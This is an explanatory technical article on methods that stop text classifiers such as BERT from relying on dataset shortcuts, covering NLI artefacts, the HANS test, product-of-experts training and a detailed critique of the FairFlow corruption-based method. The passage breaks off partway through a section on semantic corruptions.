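# Shuffling, dropping, truncating and zeroing text as stand-ins for shortcut features

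## Shortcut features, biased models and biased views of text

A text classifier learns from labelled examples to assign one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. It can score well by relying on a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Since about 2018, researchers have proposed many training methods to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts. In this literature, "bias" usually means a shortcut, not a social prejudice. Several of these methods use a deliberately damaged copy of each example. Researchers shuffle the words, drop some of them, take the model's answer after its first few layers, or set some of its internal values to zero. Each of these rules is a perturbation operator, and the damaged copy is a biased view. Researchers hope that the biased view keeps the shortcut features but loses the task signal, which is the information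 that determines the label by the definition of the task.

Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and used models about the size of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, whose standard version has roughly 110 million parameters. Current models are far larger and do better on some, but not all, of the tests below.

### Natural language inference and its artefacts

Much of this work concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock", since one woman and two men make three. It contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The hypothesis that the woman sells the sticks to support her family is neutral,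 because the premise doesn't give her reason for selling them.

The example comes from SNLI, the Stanford NLI dataset, which has about 549,000 training pairs. SNLI and its successor MNLI, which has about 393,000 training pairs and covers more genres, are the standard datasets for the task. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker received a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that the workers had fallen into habits. To write a contradiction quickly, they negated something. For a neutral sentence they added a purpose ("to help provide for her family"), and for an entailment they replaced specific words with general ones. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits.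 The sample answer for a premise about dogs in a field mentioned animals outdoors, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailments in SNLI.

Regularities like these, which come from how people collected the data, are called dataset artefacts. In SNLI, negation words such as "nobody" and "never" are such strong signs of contradiction that a simple classifier that sees only the hypothesis gets 67% of examples right, about twice the score of always guessing the most common label. Word overlap is another artefact. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three classes are roughly equal in size, about 96% of the hypotheses that use only words from the premise are entailments.

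The problem is that too few pairs in the data combine "not" with a label other than contradiction. This doesn't make any single example wrong. The hypothesis that the bamboo seller is "not taking money" does contradict its premise, and "not" is part of the reason.

### Tests that expose a shortcut

An ordinary test set cannot reveal the problem. Dataset builders usually split one pool of examples at random into training and test sets, so the same patterns appear in both. If nine in ten training pairs containing "not" are contradictions, about nine in ten such test pairs will be too, and a model that relies on "not" will score higher on both sets. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) make this point about random splits in general in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*.

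Gururangan and colleagues split the existing test pairs into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, a strong NLI model of the time, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI's test set and 72.7% on the hard part. But the hard part has artefacts of its own, because removing the contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a cue for the other two labels.

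McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote new pairs instead. Their test set, HANS, targets three rules of thumb that a model might pick up from word overlap:

- A premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- A premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
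- A premise entails any complete clause or phrase inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

For each rule, HANS has five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template and 30,000 in all. A model that follows the rules always answers "entailment" and gets half the set right, the same as random guessing, so the informative figure is accuracy on the half where the rules fail. BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set but mostly under 10% on that half. It got none of the pairs that only swap subject and object right. Linguists who had not seen HANS before scored 97% and crowdworkers 76%, with no bias towards answering "entailment".

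MNLI's training data does little to discourage the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise only, so a second shortcut could account for them. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS, so the same network could evidently learn the distinction from data that required it.

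Stress tests modify existing premise-hypothesis pairs. One test in Aakanksha Naik and colleagues' 2018 set appends "and true is true" to the hypothesis, which lowers its overlap with the premise without changing the label. Others add negation words, length mismatches or spelling errors. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested ten models on these and other adversarial sets. BERT-base fell from 83.5% on MNLI to 63.5% on the stress tests, and the larger RoBERTa from 89.9% to 73.4%. HANS and the stress tests each cover only the shortcuts their designers thought of.

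Larger models do better on HANS. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, BERT-base scored 63.8%, BERT-large 70.4% and RoBERTa-large 80.0%. In more recent work, *UNMASK* (2026), BERT-base with ordinary training on MNLI scored 84.6% on MNLI but still only 52.4% on HANS, and 9.5% on the overlap pairs that are not entailments.

### Biased models and the product of experts

Several methods that try to reduce reliance on shortcut features begin by training a second, deliberately poor classifier. This biased model predicts the label from shortcut features, and its predictions steer the training of the main model, which is meant to be robust. The biased model is discarded after training. To target negation words, it might be given only the hypothesis. To target HANS, *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2020) gave it measurements of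 overlap, such as whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise.

The simplest way to use a biased model is to reweight the examples. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, multiplied each example's loss by one minus the probability that the biased model gave to the correct label. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is multiplied by 0.1.

The product of experts combines the two models' predictions. Write p(y) for the main model's probability of label y and b(y) for the biased model's. The combined probability is

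p̂(y) = p(y) · b(y) / Σₖ p(k) · b(k),

where the sum runs over all the labels. Training lowers the loss of p̂ on the correct label, but only the main model learns from that loss. Clark and colleagues justify the formula with Bayes' rule. Suppose that the shortcut part of an example and the rest of it are independent once the label is fixed. The probability of a label given the whole example is then proportional to its probability given the rest, times its probability given the shortcut, divided by how common the label is. In MNLI the labels are about equally common, so the divisor drops out. Since b already supplies the shortcut's factor, the fit improves most if p supplies the other one.

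Suppose the pair is the premise about the bamboo seller and the hypothesis that she is not taking money, and the biased model has seen the word "not". The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model, b | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Main model, p | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Product, p · b | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.36 |
| Combined, p̂ | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |

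On its own, the main model would have a loss of −ln 0.40, or 0.92, and training would raise its score for "contradiction" with a gradient of magnitude 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. In the product, the loss is 0.08 and the gradient's magnitude is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, roughly an eighth as large, so the main model learns little from a pair whose label can already be predicted from the word "not".

If the premise instead says that the woman is giving her sticks away, the same hypothesis becomes an entailment. The biased model still gives contradiction 0.90 because the hypothesis still contains "not". If the main model gives entailment 0.40 and the other labels 0.30 each, the combined probability of entailment is only 0.07, and the force rises from 0.60 to 0.93. Pairs for which the shortcut predicts the wrong label therefore dominate the training. If the biased model gives each label a third, its factor cancels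 and the main model trains as it would have done alone.

Clark and colleagues found a weakness in each method by planting artificial shortcuts in MNLI. One shortcut was a token that almost never matched the correct label, leaving two plausible labels. The biased model then gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were almost equal and reweighting did poorly. The product of experts failed when a second token showed whether the planted shortcut was reliable, which breaks the independence assumption. Where the shortcut was unreliable, the main model learned to subtract the biased model's prediction before the two were combined. It gave the label indicated by the shortcut an average probability of 22.5%, whereas a model without the shortcut would have given it 33%.

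On real data the gains are solid but limited to the shortcut that the biased model captures. Liu and colleagues used the product of experts with a biased model of word overlap and raised BERT-base from 63.8% to 71.0% on HANS. The same correction lowered its score from 73.9% to 70.1% on a test of misleading surface patterns in MNLI.

### A corruption in place of a known shortcut

All of these methods require someone to know what the shortcut is. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues say that their method needs this knowledge beforehand, and for most datasets nobody has it. *UNMASK* searches for candidate shortcuts automatically. When the shortcuts it finds are used with the product of experts, BERT-base reaches 63.8% on HANS. Another approach uses a weak or barely trained model as the biased model, on the grounds that shortcuts are easy to learn. In support of this, Du and colleagues found that models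 pick up shortcut words in the earliest stage of training.

*Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) argues for another option, corrupting the input. If a corruption removes everything that bears on the true answer, a model that still predicts the label better than chance must be using shortcut features. The researcher therefore needs to know how to destroy the task signal, but not what the shortcut is. The paper also states formally what a corruption must satisfy for this to work. In NLI, even destroying the task signal is hard to do cleanly, because the signal is not a set of words that one could delete.

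*FairFlow* (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) uses four kinds of operators, two on the text and two on the model. The bamboo seller example can illustrate each.

Shuffling the tokens of both sentences might turn the premise into "men a sticks loading two woman to dock selling on talking bamboo a" and the hypothesis into "sticks for not her a taking any is money woman of". This is meant to remove grammar, and with it the information about who does what to whom. It keeps the word "not", the word overlap between the sentences, and their lengths.

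Dropping can remove a whole sentence or scattered words. Without the premise, the input says only that a woman is not taking money for any of her sticks, so there is no relation between premise and hypothesis to judge. Cheng and Amiri also drop tokens at random, half of them when the input has two parts, which could leave "woman sticks talking two on dock" and "is not money any her". The aim is to leave too little evidence to justify an answer. Because the tokens are chosen at random, "not" may or may not remain.

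The next operator leaves the text unchanged and takes the prediction from the first few layers of the network. BERT-base has twelve layers, and each updates the representation of every token using the other tokens. Stopping early is supposed to remove the comparison between selling sticks and not taking money while keeping the information that "not" is present, on the assumption that later layers make the comparison. Du and colleagues' finding supports this only indirectly, since it concerns the early stage of training and not the early layers of a trained network.

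The last operation is zeroing. The full network encodes the pair as a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base), and the operator sets a large share of them to zero. Zeroing 90% leaves about 77. Cheng and Amiri reason that a model should not be able to recover the correct label from such a damaged representation. Their argument concerns the task signal, and it gives no particular reason to think that the trace of "not" would be among the remaining numbers.

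### What a biased view is for, and how it can fail

Researchers put biased views to three uses, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Puli and colleagues train a biased model on the corrupted view of the text, where it learns to predict "contradiction" from the shuffled bamboo pair. They then use its predictions in a product of experts or a reweighting scheme to train the main model on the intact text.

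Cheng and Amiri show the view to the main model itself and train it to give each of the three labels a probability of one third. The model must still answer "contradiction" on the intact pair. They concede that in some tasks one part of the input is enough to determine the label, so equal probabilities "may seem counter-intuitive" there, but they expect the gain in robustness to be worth it.

The remaining use is to measure shortcuts in a dataset rather than to build a robust model. If accuracy holds up on damaged text, the researcher concludes that the dataset contains artefacts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models and older classifiers this way. They deleted every noun and computed how much of its above-chance accuracy each system kept. RoBERTa-base scored 87.8% on intact MNLI and kept 72% of its margin over chance, for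 an accuracy of about 73%. Every system that answered directly kept between 36 and 72% on MNLI, but only 14 to 29% on ANLI, an NLI dataset whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models. One model that reasons before it answers kept about the same share on both datasets. The pattern also held on 368 new pairs that none of the models could have seen, which makes it less likely that memorisation of MNLI explains the results.

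An operator can go wrong by leaving task signal in the text. The shuffled bamboo pair still contains "selling" on one side and "not", "taking" and "money" on the other, and a reader could reasonably guess the label from those words. A biased model trained on such views learns some of the real task, so the product of experts holds the main model back on examples it ought to learn from. Undecided training would penalise the main model for using valid evidence, and a measurement would count real understanding as an artefact. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found a similar problem with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Accuracy survived the corruption because the models could answer many of the questions using biomedical knowledge.

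The opposite failure is to destroy the shortcut along with the task signal. Puli and colleagues give the extreme example of an image in which random noise has replaced every pixel. A biased model trained on such views has no information about the label, so it gives every label about the same probability, and the product of experts reduces to ordinary training. A main model can learn to make uncertain predictions on noise and still rely on "not" whenever the text is intact. A dataset full of artefacts would also appear free of them if it were tested with such views. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that MNLI pairs a model could solve from the hypothesis alone were less affected than the rest by most corruptions, but more affected when the corruption removed function words, which include many of the cue words.

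The same operator can work for one shortcut and fail for another. Dropping the premise keeps every negation word in the hypothesis but removes all word overlap, which requires both sentences.

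## FairFlow, which trains a model to be undecided on corrupted views

FairFlow trains the main model on intact and corrupted text together, and teaches it to be undecided on the corrupted text by assigning every label equal probability. Cheng and Amiri presented the method at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2024. It doesn't need a description of the shortcut or a separate biased model.

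With BERT, FairFlow raised accuracy on HANS from 60.7% to 68.4% and slightly improved it on MNLI. It is less clear that the corruptions produced this gain by making the model ignore shortcuts, because the experiment on single operators contains duplicated figures and the network can produce undecided outputs on corrupted text without changing how it classifies ordinary text.

### Why a model should be undecided

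The idea is older than FairFlow. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets*, argued that a hypothesis without its premise should give a model no information about the label. One remedy they suggested was a training loss that enforces this.

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, applied similar reasoning to shuffled and thinned-out text. They called a corruption "destructive" if it leaves text for which no label is correct. On such text, a reliable model should repeat its original prediction only as often as chance. Its confidence (the probability it gives the label it picks) should be near one third when there are three labels. RoBERTa-base, however, kept 79.4% of its MNLI predictions after they shuffled one of the two sentences. Its average confidence across all their corruptions of MNLI was 94.6%, only slightly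 below the 98.3% on intact text.

This argument depends on the corrupted text having no correct label. Gupta and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether sentences were comprehensible, and the workers said no for 94% of the shuffled sentences and 8% of the intact ones. But the workers didn't try to guess the NLI label, which a reader can still infer from the remaining words, as in the shuffled bamboo pair.

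A model could also sensibly give an answer other than equal probabilities. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways a model might treat shuffled sentence pairs. It could label them all neutral, since a scrambled sentence has no truth conditions and so cannot entail or contradict anything. It could fail to interpret them and assign every label equal probability. Or it could ignore word order and give the same label it gives the original pair, which is closest to what the tested models did.

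Both groups tried to correct this through training. Gupta and colleagues lowered the model's confidence on corrupted text, or let it reject such text as invalid, and found that accuracy on intact text did not fall. Sinha and colleagues trained the model to spread its probability over the labels (high entropy) when given shuffled pairs. FairFlow adds corruptions inside the network and uses a different kind of loss.

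### The operators and their heads

Cheng and Amiri use six operators. They call the four that change the text explicit and the two that change the model's processing implicit.

| Operator | Type | Setting for a pair of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Explicit | Puts all tokens in random order |
| Token drop | Explicit | Removes a random 50% of the tokens in each sentence |
| Premise drop | Explicit | Removes the whole premise |
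| Hypothesis drop | Explicit | Removes the whole hypothesis |
| Layer drop | Implicit | Keeps the first 2 of BERT's 12 layers |
| Zeroing | Implicit | Sets 90% of the values in the final representation to zero |

The 50% comes from a general rule that token drop removes 1/p of the tokens from an input with p parts. A text with only one part can be cut into segments, so the method also works outside sentence-pair tasks.

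An encoder f turns each text into a representation, and all the branches share it. For an intact example x, the main classifier turns f(x) into one score per label. Each corrupted view instead goes to a small network of its own, called a head:

- z_shuffle = head_shuffle( f( shuffle(x) ) )
- z_layer = head_layer( f₁₋₂(x) ), where f₁₋₂ is the encoder's first two layers
- z_zero = head_zero( zero( f(x) ) )

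Token drop and the two sentence drops follow the same pattern as shuffling. Each head has two linear layers separated by a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and outputs one score per label. Only the main classifier labels new text.

The layer-drop branch serves the same purpose as the weak model that some earlier methods train beforehand. FairFlow obtains this branch from the network it is training.

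### The contrastive loss

Cheng and Amiri use a contrastive loss to make a head undecided, rather than the obvious method of penalising it whenever its probabilities differ from one third. The contrastive loss makes the outputs of examples in the same group more similar and those of different groups less similar. They adapted it from the supervised contrastive loss that Prannay Khosla and colleagues introduced in 2020.

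Start with a batch of n intact examples and corrupt each one. Then add a dummy example whose output is permanently uniform, with the same value for every label. The batch now has 2n + 1 members. The corrupted examples and the dummy form one group, and the intact examples form one group per label, which makes four groups in NLI. The loss is

L_debias = Σᵢ −(1/|G(i)|) Σⱼ log [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ].

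Here zᵢ is the list of label scores for example i, and the dot product zᵢ·zⱼ measures how similar two lists are. The sum over j covers G(i), the other members of i's group, and the sum over k covers everything in the batch except i. The temperature τ controls how much differences in similarity matter.

The full training loss is

L = L_CE + 0.1 · L_debias,

where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss on the intact examples.

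Suppose a batch contains two intact pairs from the bamboo example, a contradiction ("not taking money for any of her sticks") and an entailment ("at least three people on a loading dock"). Shuffling each gives two corrupted pairs, and the dummy brings the total to five. The scores below are invented, and τ is 1. Each list is in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction and is rescaled to unit length.

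Suppose the head gives the shuffled contradiction pair the scores (0, 0, 1), so it still favours "contradiction". Its term in the loss compares it with the other four members:

| Compared with | Same group? | Scores | Dot product | exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled entailment pair | Yes | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) | 0.33 | 1.40 |
| Dummy | Yes | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 0.58 | 1.78 |
| Intact contradiction pair | No | (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82) | 0.82 | 2.26 |
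| Intact entailment pair | No | (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) | −0.41 | 0.66 |

The last column adds up to 6.10, so the term is −½ [ln(1.40/6.10) + ln(1.78/6.10)] = 1.35. It is high because the shuffled pair resembles the intact contradiction pair more than it resembles its own group. If training changes the shuffled pair's scores to (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), its dot products with the two intact pairs fall to zero and the term drops to 1.01.

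The two intact pairs have different labels, so neither has a partner in this small batch. Cheng and Amiri use batches of 32, in which an intact contradiction will usually have about ten partners. The loss then also pulls intact contradictions towards one another, and would do so even without corrupted text.

This example assumes that the scores are rescaled. Cheng and Amiri do not state whether they do this, nor do they give τ. Rescaling matters because ordinary probabilities add up to one, so their dot product with the dummy would always be one third. The dummy would then have no effect on the prediction. With raw scores, the dot product is the average score, which can rise without the prediction becoming more even. Khosla and colleagues' original loss does rescale, so FairFlow probably does too. The equations cover a single operator, and Cheng and Amiri do not explain how the full model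 combines six.

### Results on three tasks and three models

Cheng and Amiri tested FairFlow on three tasks:

- **MNLI.** The additional tests are the stress tests, HANS and, to see whether the training transfers to another dataset, SNLI.
- **QQP.** The model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The additional tests are similar stress tests, PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning, and the paraphrase dataset MRPC for transfer.
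- **PGR.** The model decides whether a text links a gene to a physical trait. The stress test contains examples in which both names occur fewer than five times.

The table shows the change from ordinary training to FairFlow. Scores for MNLI and its additional tests are accuracies. The rest are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

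| Test | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4 → 84.9 | 88.1 → 88.3 | 80.4 → 82.2 |
| MNLI stress tests | 55.8 → 63.6 | 75.3 → 77.2 | 54.0 → 55.6 |
| HANS | 60.7 → 68.4 | 66.4 → 70.4 | 52.1 → 56.1 |
| SNLI | 80.1 → 81.1 | 81.0 → 81.2 | 75.2 → 76.7 |
| QQP | 89.1 → 91.8 | 92.2 → 93.3 | 84.5 → 86.3 |
| QQP stress tests | 59.3 → 78.4 | 63.5 → 68.4 | 67.3 → 69.3 |
| PAWS | 40.8 → 51.5 | 44.7 → 51.8 | 57.7 → 64.7 |
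| MRPC | 61.8 → 68.3 | 68.3 → 68.6 | 65.1 → 80.4 |
| PGR | 67.1 → 67.7 | 69.3 → 71.4 | 56.5 → 58.6 |
| PGR stress test | 54.3 → 55.8 | 57.1 → 58.3 | 54.2 → 55.8 |

All thirty scores went up, including those on the ordinary test sets, where many other methods lose accuracy. But the gains on the harder tests depended heavily on the model. On the MNLI stress tests, BERT gained 7.8 points, RoBERTa 1.9 and GPT-2 1.6. On HANS, BERT gained 7.7 points and the other two gained 4.0 each. The largest gain in the table was 19.1 points, for BERT on the QQP stress tests, where RoBERTa gained 4.9 and GPT-2 gained 2.0.

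Cheng and Amiri say RoBERTa gains less because it is a stronger encoder and has less to correct. That doesn't explain why GPT-2 gains less than BERT on HANS and the MNLI stress tests, since it starts below BERT on both, as well as on MNLI. With FairFlow, GPT-2 scores 56.1% on HANS, not far above the 50% that a model would get by always answering "entailment".

The paper's introduction reports an average gain of 10.2 points over competing methods on the stress tests. For BERT, the average gain over ordinary training is close to that, at 9.5 points. Across all three models, it is 4.6 points, from 60.1 to 64.7.

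FairFlow's lead over the best competing methods on HANS is small. With BERT, READ, which corrects for shortcuts in the network's attention layers, also scored 68.4%, although its accuracy on MNLI fell to 79.6%. IEGDB, which uses an ensemble of biased classifiers, scored 67.2% when Cheng and Amiri reimplemented it. They say they could not reproduce the 72.4% that its developers had reported. With RoBERTa, FairFlow scored 70.4% and READ 70.3%.

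Cheng and Amiri also used their corrupted views to supply the biased predictions in a product of experts, which helps separate the effect of the views from that of the undecided training. With BERT, a product of experts with a hypothesis-only biased model scored 57.8% on the MNLI stress tests and 66.3% on HANS. Replacing the hypothesis-only model with the FairFlow views raised the scores to 62.3% and 67.5%. Undecided training added a further 1.3 points on the stress tests and 0.9 on HANS, so most of the advantage over the hypothesis-only model came from using more views.

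### The ablation and its duplicated figures

Cheng and Amiri trained BERT on MNLI with one operator at a time, and then with all but one, to find out what each operator contributes.

| Operator | Only this one: MNLI / stress / SNLI | All except this one: MNLI / stress / SNLI | HANS, only this one | HANS, all except this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise drop | 84.6 / 61.6 / 80.6 | 84.6 / 61.6 / 80.6 | 65.5 | 63.2 |
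| Hypothesis drop | 84.6 / 61.6 / 80.6 | 84.6 / 61.6 / 80.6 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| Token drop | 84.8 / 62.1 / 80.0 | 84.8 / 62.1 / 80.0 | 64.2 | 63.8 |
| Shuffle | 84.8 / 62.1 / 80.0 | 84.8 / 62.1 / 80.0 | 63.9 | 65.3 |
| Layer drop | 84.8 / 62.0 / 80.4 | 84.5 / 60.5 / 80.4 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
| Zeroing | 84.8 / 62.3 / 80.0 | 84.5 / 60.5 / 80.4 | 66.5 | 62.7 |

The table cannot support FairFlow's conclusion that every operator helps, because many of its scores appear to be copied. For each of the four text operators, the model trained with only that operator and the model trained with the other five have identical scores on MNLI, the stress tests and SNLI. One match between such different training runs could be a coincidence, but twelve matches to the first decimal place almost certainly mean that someone copied scores from one half of the table to the other. It is impossible to tell which half is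 right. The two sentence drops also share all three scores, as do token drop and shuffling.

The HANS figures are the only ones that all differ, but they have problems too. The score without debiasing is 56.2% here but 60.7% in the main results for BERT, while the full model scores 68.4% in both. The full method therefore gains 12.2 points over the lower baseline or 7.7 over the higher one. A single operator gains 7.7 to 10.3 points over the lower baseline and 3.2 to 5.8 over the higher one.

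The HANS scores also don't rise consistently with the number of operators. Models with one operator average 65.3%, models with five average 63.4%, and the model with all six reaches 68.4%. Zeroing alone gives 66.5%, but zeroing together with the four text operators gives 62.5%. If the operators complemented one another, five should do better than one. Combining a text operator with layer drop or zeroing gained between 8.8 and 10.6 points, about the same as the better single operators. Differences between training runs could produce this pattern, but Cheng and Amiri give neither the number of runs nor the spread, so the ranking of the operators is not reliable.

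### Do the gains show artefacts in the premises?

Dropping the premise and dropping the hypothesis led to similar scores. Cheng and Amiri infer that MNLI's premises contain dataset artefacts, "potentially as much as" its hypotheses, and that other researchers have overlooked them. If training a model to be undecided on a corrupted view helps by removing any shortcut in that view, equal gains would suggest equally strong shortcuts.

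But the premise alone can offer few shortcuts in this dataset, because crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis per label for every premise. Each premise therefore appears with "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" about equally often, and a model that sees only the premise can do little better than guess. This is why Tan and colleagues did not run a premise-only test on SNLI. Their hypothesis-only classifier reached 64% on SNLI and 51% on MNLI, well above the one third expected from guessing, so the hypothesis is a much larger source of shortcuts than the premise.

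Dropping the hypothesis leaves a premise-only view, for which equal probabilities are the right answer and ordinary training would already favour them. Making the model undecided on this view should therefore do little, since there is hardly any shortcut to remove. Yet in the ablation, dropping the hypothesis gave a HANS score of 66.3%, the second-highest of any single operator.

The HANS results weaken the inference further. HANS targets word overlap, which dropping either sentence removes. Shuffling preserves overlap completely, so if the explanation were right, it should be the best text operator for HANS. Instead, it had the lowest score of all six operators, 63.9%. The differences are small enough to be noise, and they don't support the idea that an operator helps by exposing the shortcut it preserves.

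A model that cannot answer from either sentence alone may have to compare the two, but it could do so by counting shared words. A model that relies entirely on overlap could be perfectly undecided when a sentence is missing and still fail HANS. The similar gains suggest that something other than the content of the views causes the improvement, more than they suggest that MNLI's premises are full of artefacts.

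### Could the heads do all the work?

The separate heads suggest what that something might be. What follows is an analysis of the published equations and not an experimental result.

FairFlow requires undecided outputs from the heads, while the main classifier sees only intact examples. Write h for the encoder's representation of a corrupted view. Its head computes

z = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

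If training sets every weight in W₂ to zero and all three values in b₂ to 1, the head outputs (1, 1, 1) for any text. It is perfectly undecided because it ignores its input. The head's gradient reaches the encoder through W₂, so it is also zero. The encoder can still record that "not" is present, and the main classifier can still treat it as a sign of contradiction. Given the shuffled bamboo pair, the main classifier could still predict "contradiction" with 95% confidence.

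Training does not necessarily reach this solution. The heads start with random weights, so the corrupted views affect the encoder at least for a while. It would take an experiment to find out how much these views change the encoder before the heads learn to ignore their input.

If the heads do become constant, the contrastive loss still acts on the intact examples. It pulls examples with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart, which might improve robustness even without the corruptions. It also pushes intact examples away from the uniform output, but the classifier can do this by lowering all three scores equally, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Cheng and Amiri did not train a model with the contrastive loss on intact examples alone, so their results cannot separate the effect of grouping examples by label from that of the corrupted views.

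Two of their results fit this explanation. First, the six operators destroy very different things, yet their HANS scores when used alone are within 2.6 points of one another. Second, Cheng and Amiri ran an experiment in which the corrupted text did go through the main classifier. They added shuffled and incomplete pairs to the training data with the label "not entailment" and trained BERT in the ordinary way. Accuracy rose from 55.8% to 59.1% on the stress tests but only from 60.7% to 61.0% on HANS. The small gain on HANS is surprising, since a shuffled pair with high overlap and that label is a direct counterexample to the overlap rule. The comparison isn't clean, because this experiment left out layer drop and zeroing and used a fixed label instead of equal probabilities.

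The product of experts that uses the same views scored 67.5% on HANS, which is evidence that corruptions can be useful without the contrastive loss. But in that method the corrupted views supply biased predictions, so the result doesn't show whether training a model to be undecided on them changes the main classifier.

The paper's efficiency figures raise doubts about the heads' structure. Cheng and Amiri report that FairFlow adds "2 × 2K" parameters to BERT. One linear layer from BERT's 768 values to three labels has 2,307 parameters, so this figure fits two linear heads. Six linear heads would need about 14,000 parameters, and a single two-layer head with 768 values in the middle would need almost 600,000. The training time also seems low for four text operators, since each needs its own pass through the encoder. Training took 4.9 hours, compared with 4.2 hours without debiasing. The figures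 may describe a version with fewer operators. A linear head could become constant just as easily.

The code would resolve some of these questions, but it isn't available. Cheng and Amiri's public repository has a single commit with a README file, which includes a note that the code is still being cleaned up.

A simple test would be to give corrupted text to the trained main classifier and record its confidence, as Gupta and colleagues did with RoBERTa. If confidence stayed high, the separate heads would have learned to be undecided while the main classifier had not. Cheng and Amiri report only scores on intact test examples. Another test would be to replace the heads with the main classifier itself during training, so that the indecision could not be confined to the heads.

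### Comparisons with later work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated FairFlow. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) cite it among related methods in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* but do not test it. The HANS comparison in *UNMASK* also omits it.

In a later paper, Korakakis and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI five times in the ordinary way and got an average of 62.9% on the stress tests, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Cheng and Amiri report 55.8% for ordinary training and 63.6% with FairFlow. FairFlow therefore brought BERT roughly to the level that Korakakis and colleagues measured without any debiasing. The two groups may have included different stress tests or averaged them differently, which could account for this. But much of the 7.8-point gain may reflect an unusually low starting point.

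Scores for ordinary BERT-base on HANS vary even more between papers. The average was 62.4% in the experiments by Korakakis and colleagues and 52.4% in *UNMASK*, a 10-point gap that is larger than FairFlow's gain of 7.7 points. The standard deviation between runs was only 1.3 points in the first paper and 1.7 in the second, so a 7.7-point gain within one setup is unlikely to be chance alone, but scores from different papers are hard to compare.

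The product of experts' results vary in the same way. It scored 63.8% on HANS in *UNMASK*, with a standard deviation of 4.1, and 69.7% in the experiments by Korakakis and colleagues. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a version with hand-made features of the shortcuts in HANS reached 69.8%. Methods designed around a known shortcut have an advantage over FairFlow, so a slightly lower score would not be a failure for FairFlow.

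Methods that need no prior information about the shortcut are a fairer comparison. One of them, InterpoLL by Korakakis and colleagues, uses a small model to find examples on which the shortcut fails, and mixes their representations into those of other examples with the same label. BERT-base reached 75.6% on HANS with InterpoLL, 13.2 points above ordinary training in the same experiments. Four other methods of this kind scored between 69.9% and 72.4%. All five are above FairFlow's 68.4%, although their baseline was also 1.7 points higher than FairFlow's. On the stress tests, InterpoLL gained 3.6 points and the other four slightly lowered the score. InterpoLL also raised HANS accuracy from 78.9% to 84.5% on T5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters. FairFlow has no published results on a model of that size.

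## Semantic corruptions and the conditions under which they isolate a shortcut

Cheng and Amiri chose FairFlow's corruptions by intuition. Puli and colleagues had already worked out when a biased model trained on corrupted text is as good as one trained on the shortcut itself. The corrupted text must keep everything about the shortcut that helps predict the label, and it must reveal nothing more about the task signal. They call a transformation that meets the second condition a semantic corruption. The journal version of their work appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in June 2024.

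Shuffling and masking meet both conditions exactly in two small numerical examples. In real text they can only come close to meeting them, and nobody can measure how close without knowing the shortcuts. Even so, shuffling raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by three to five points.

### A family of datasets

The theory assumes that the training and test data come from one family of distributions, whose members differ only in how often the shortcut goes with each label. Write y for the label, x* for the task signal, z for the shortcut feature and x for the text. (Puli and colleagues call x* the semantics and z the nuisance.) Every member D of the family has the form

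p_D(y, z, x*, x) = p(y, x*) · p_D(z | y) · p(x | z, x*).

- p(y, x*) describes how the label goes with the task signal. It is the same in every dataset, since the meaning of "contradiction" doesn't change.
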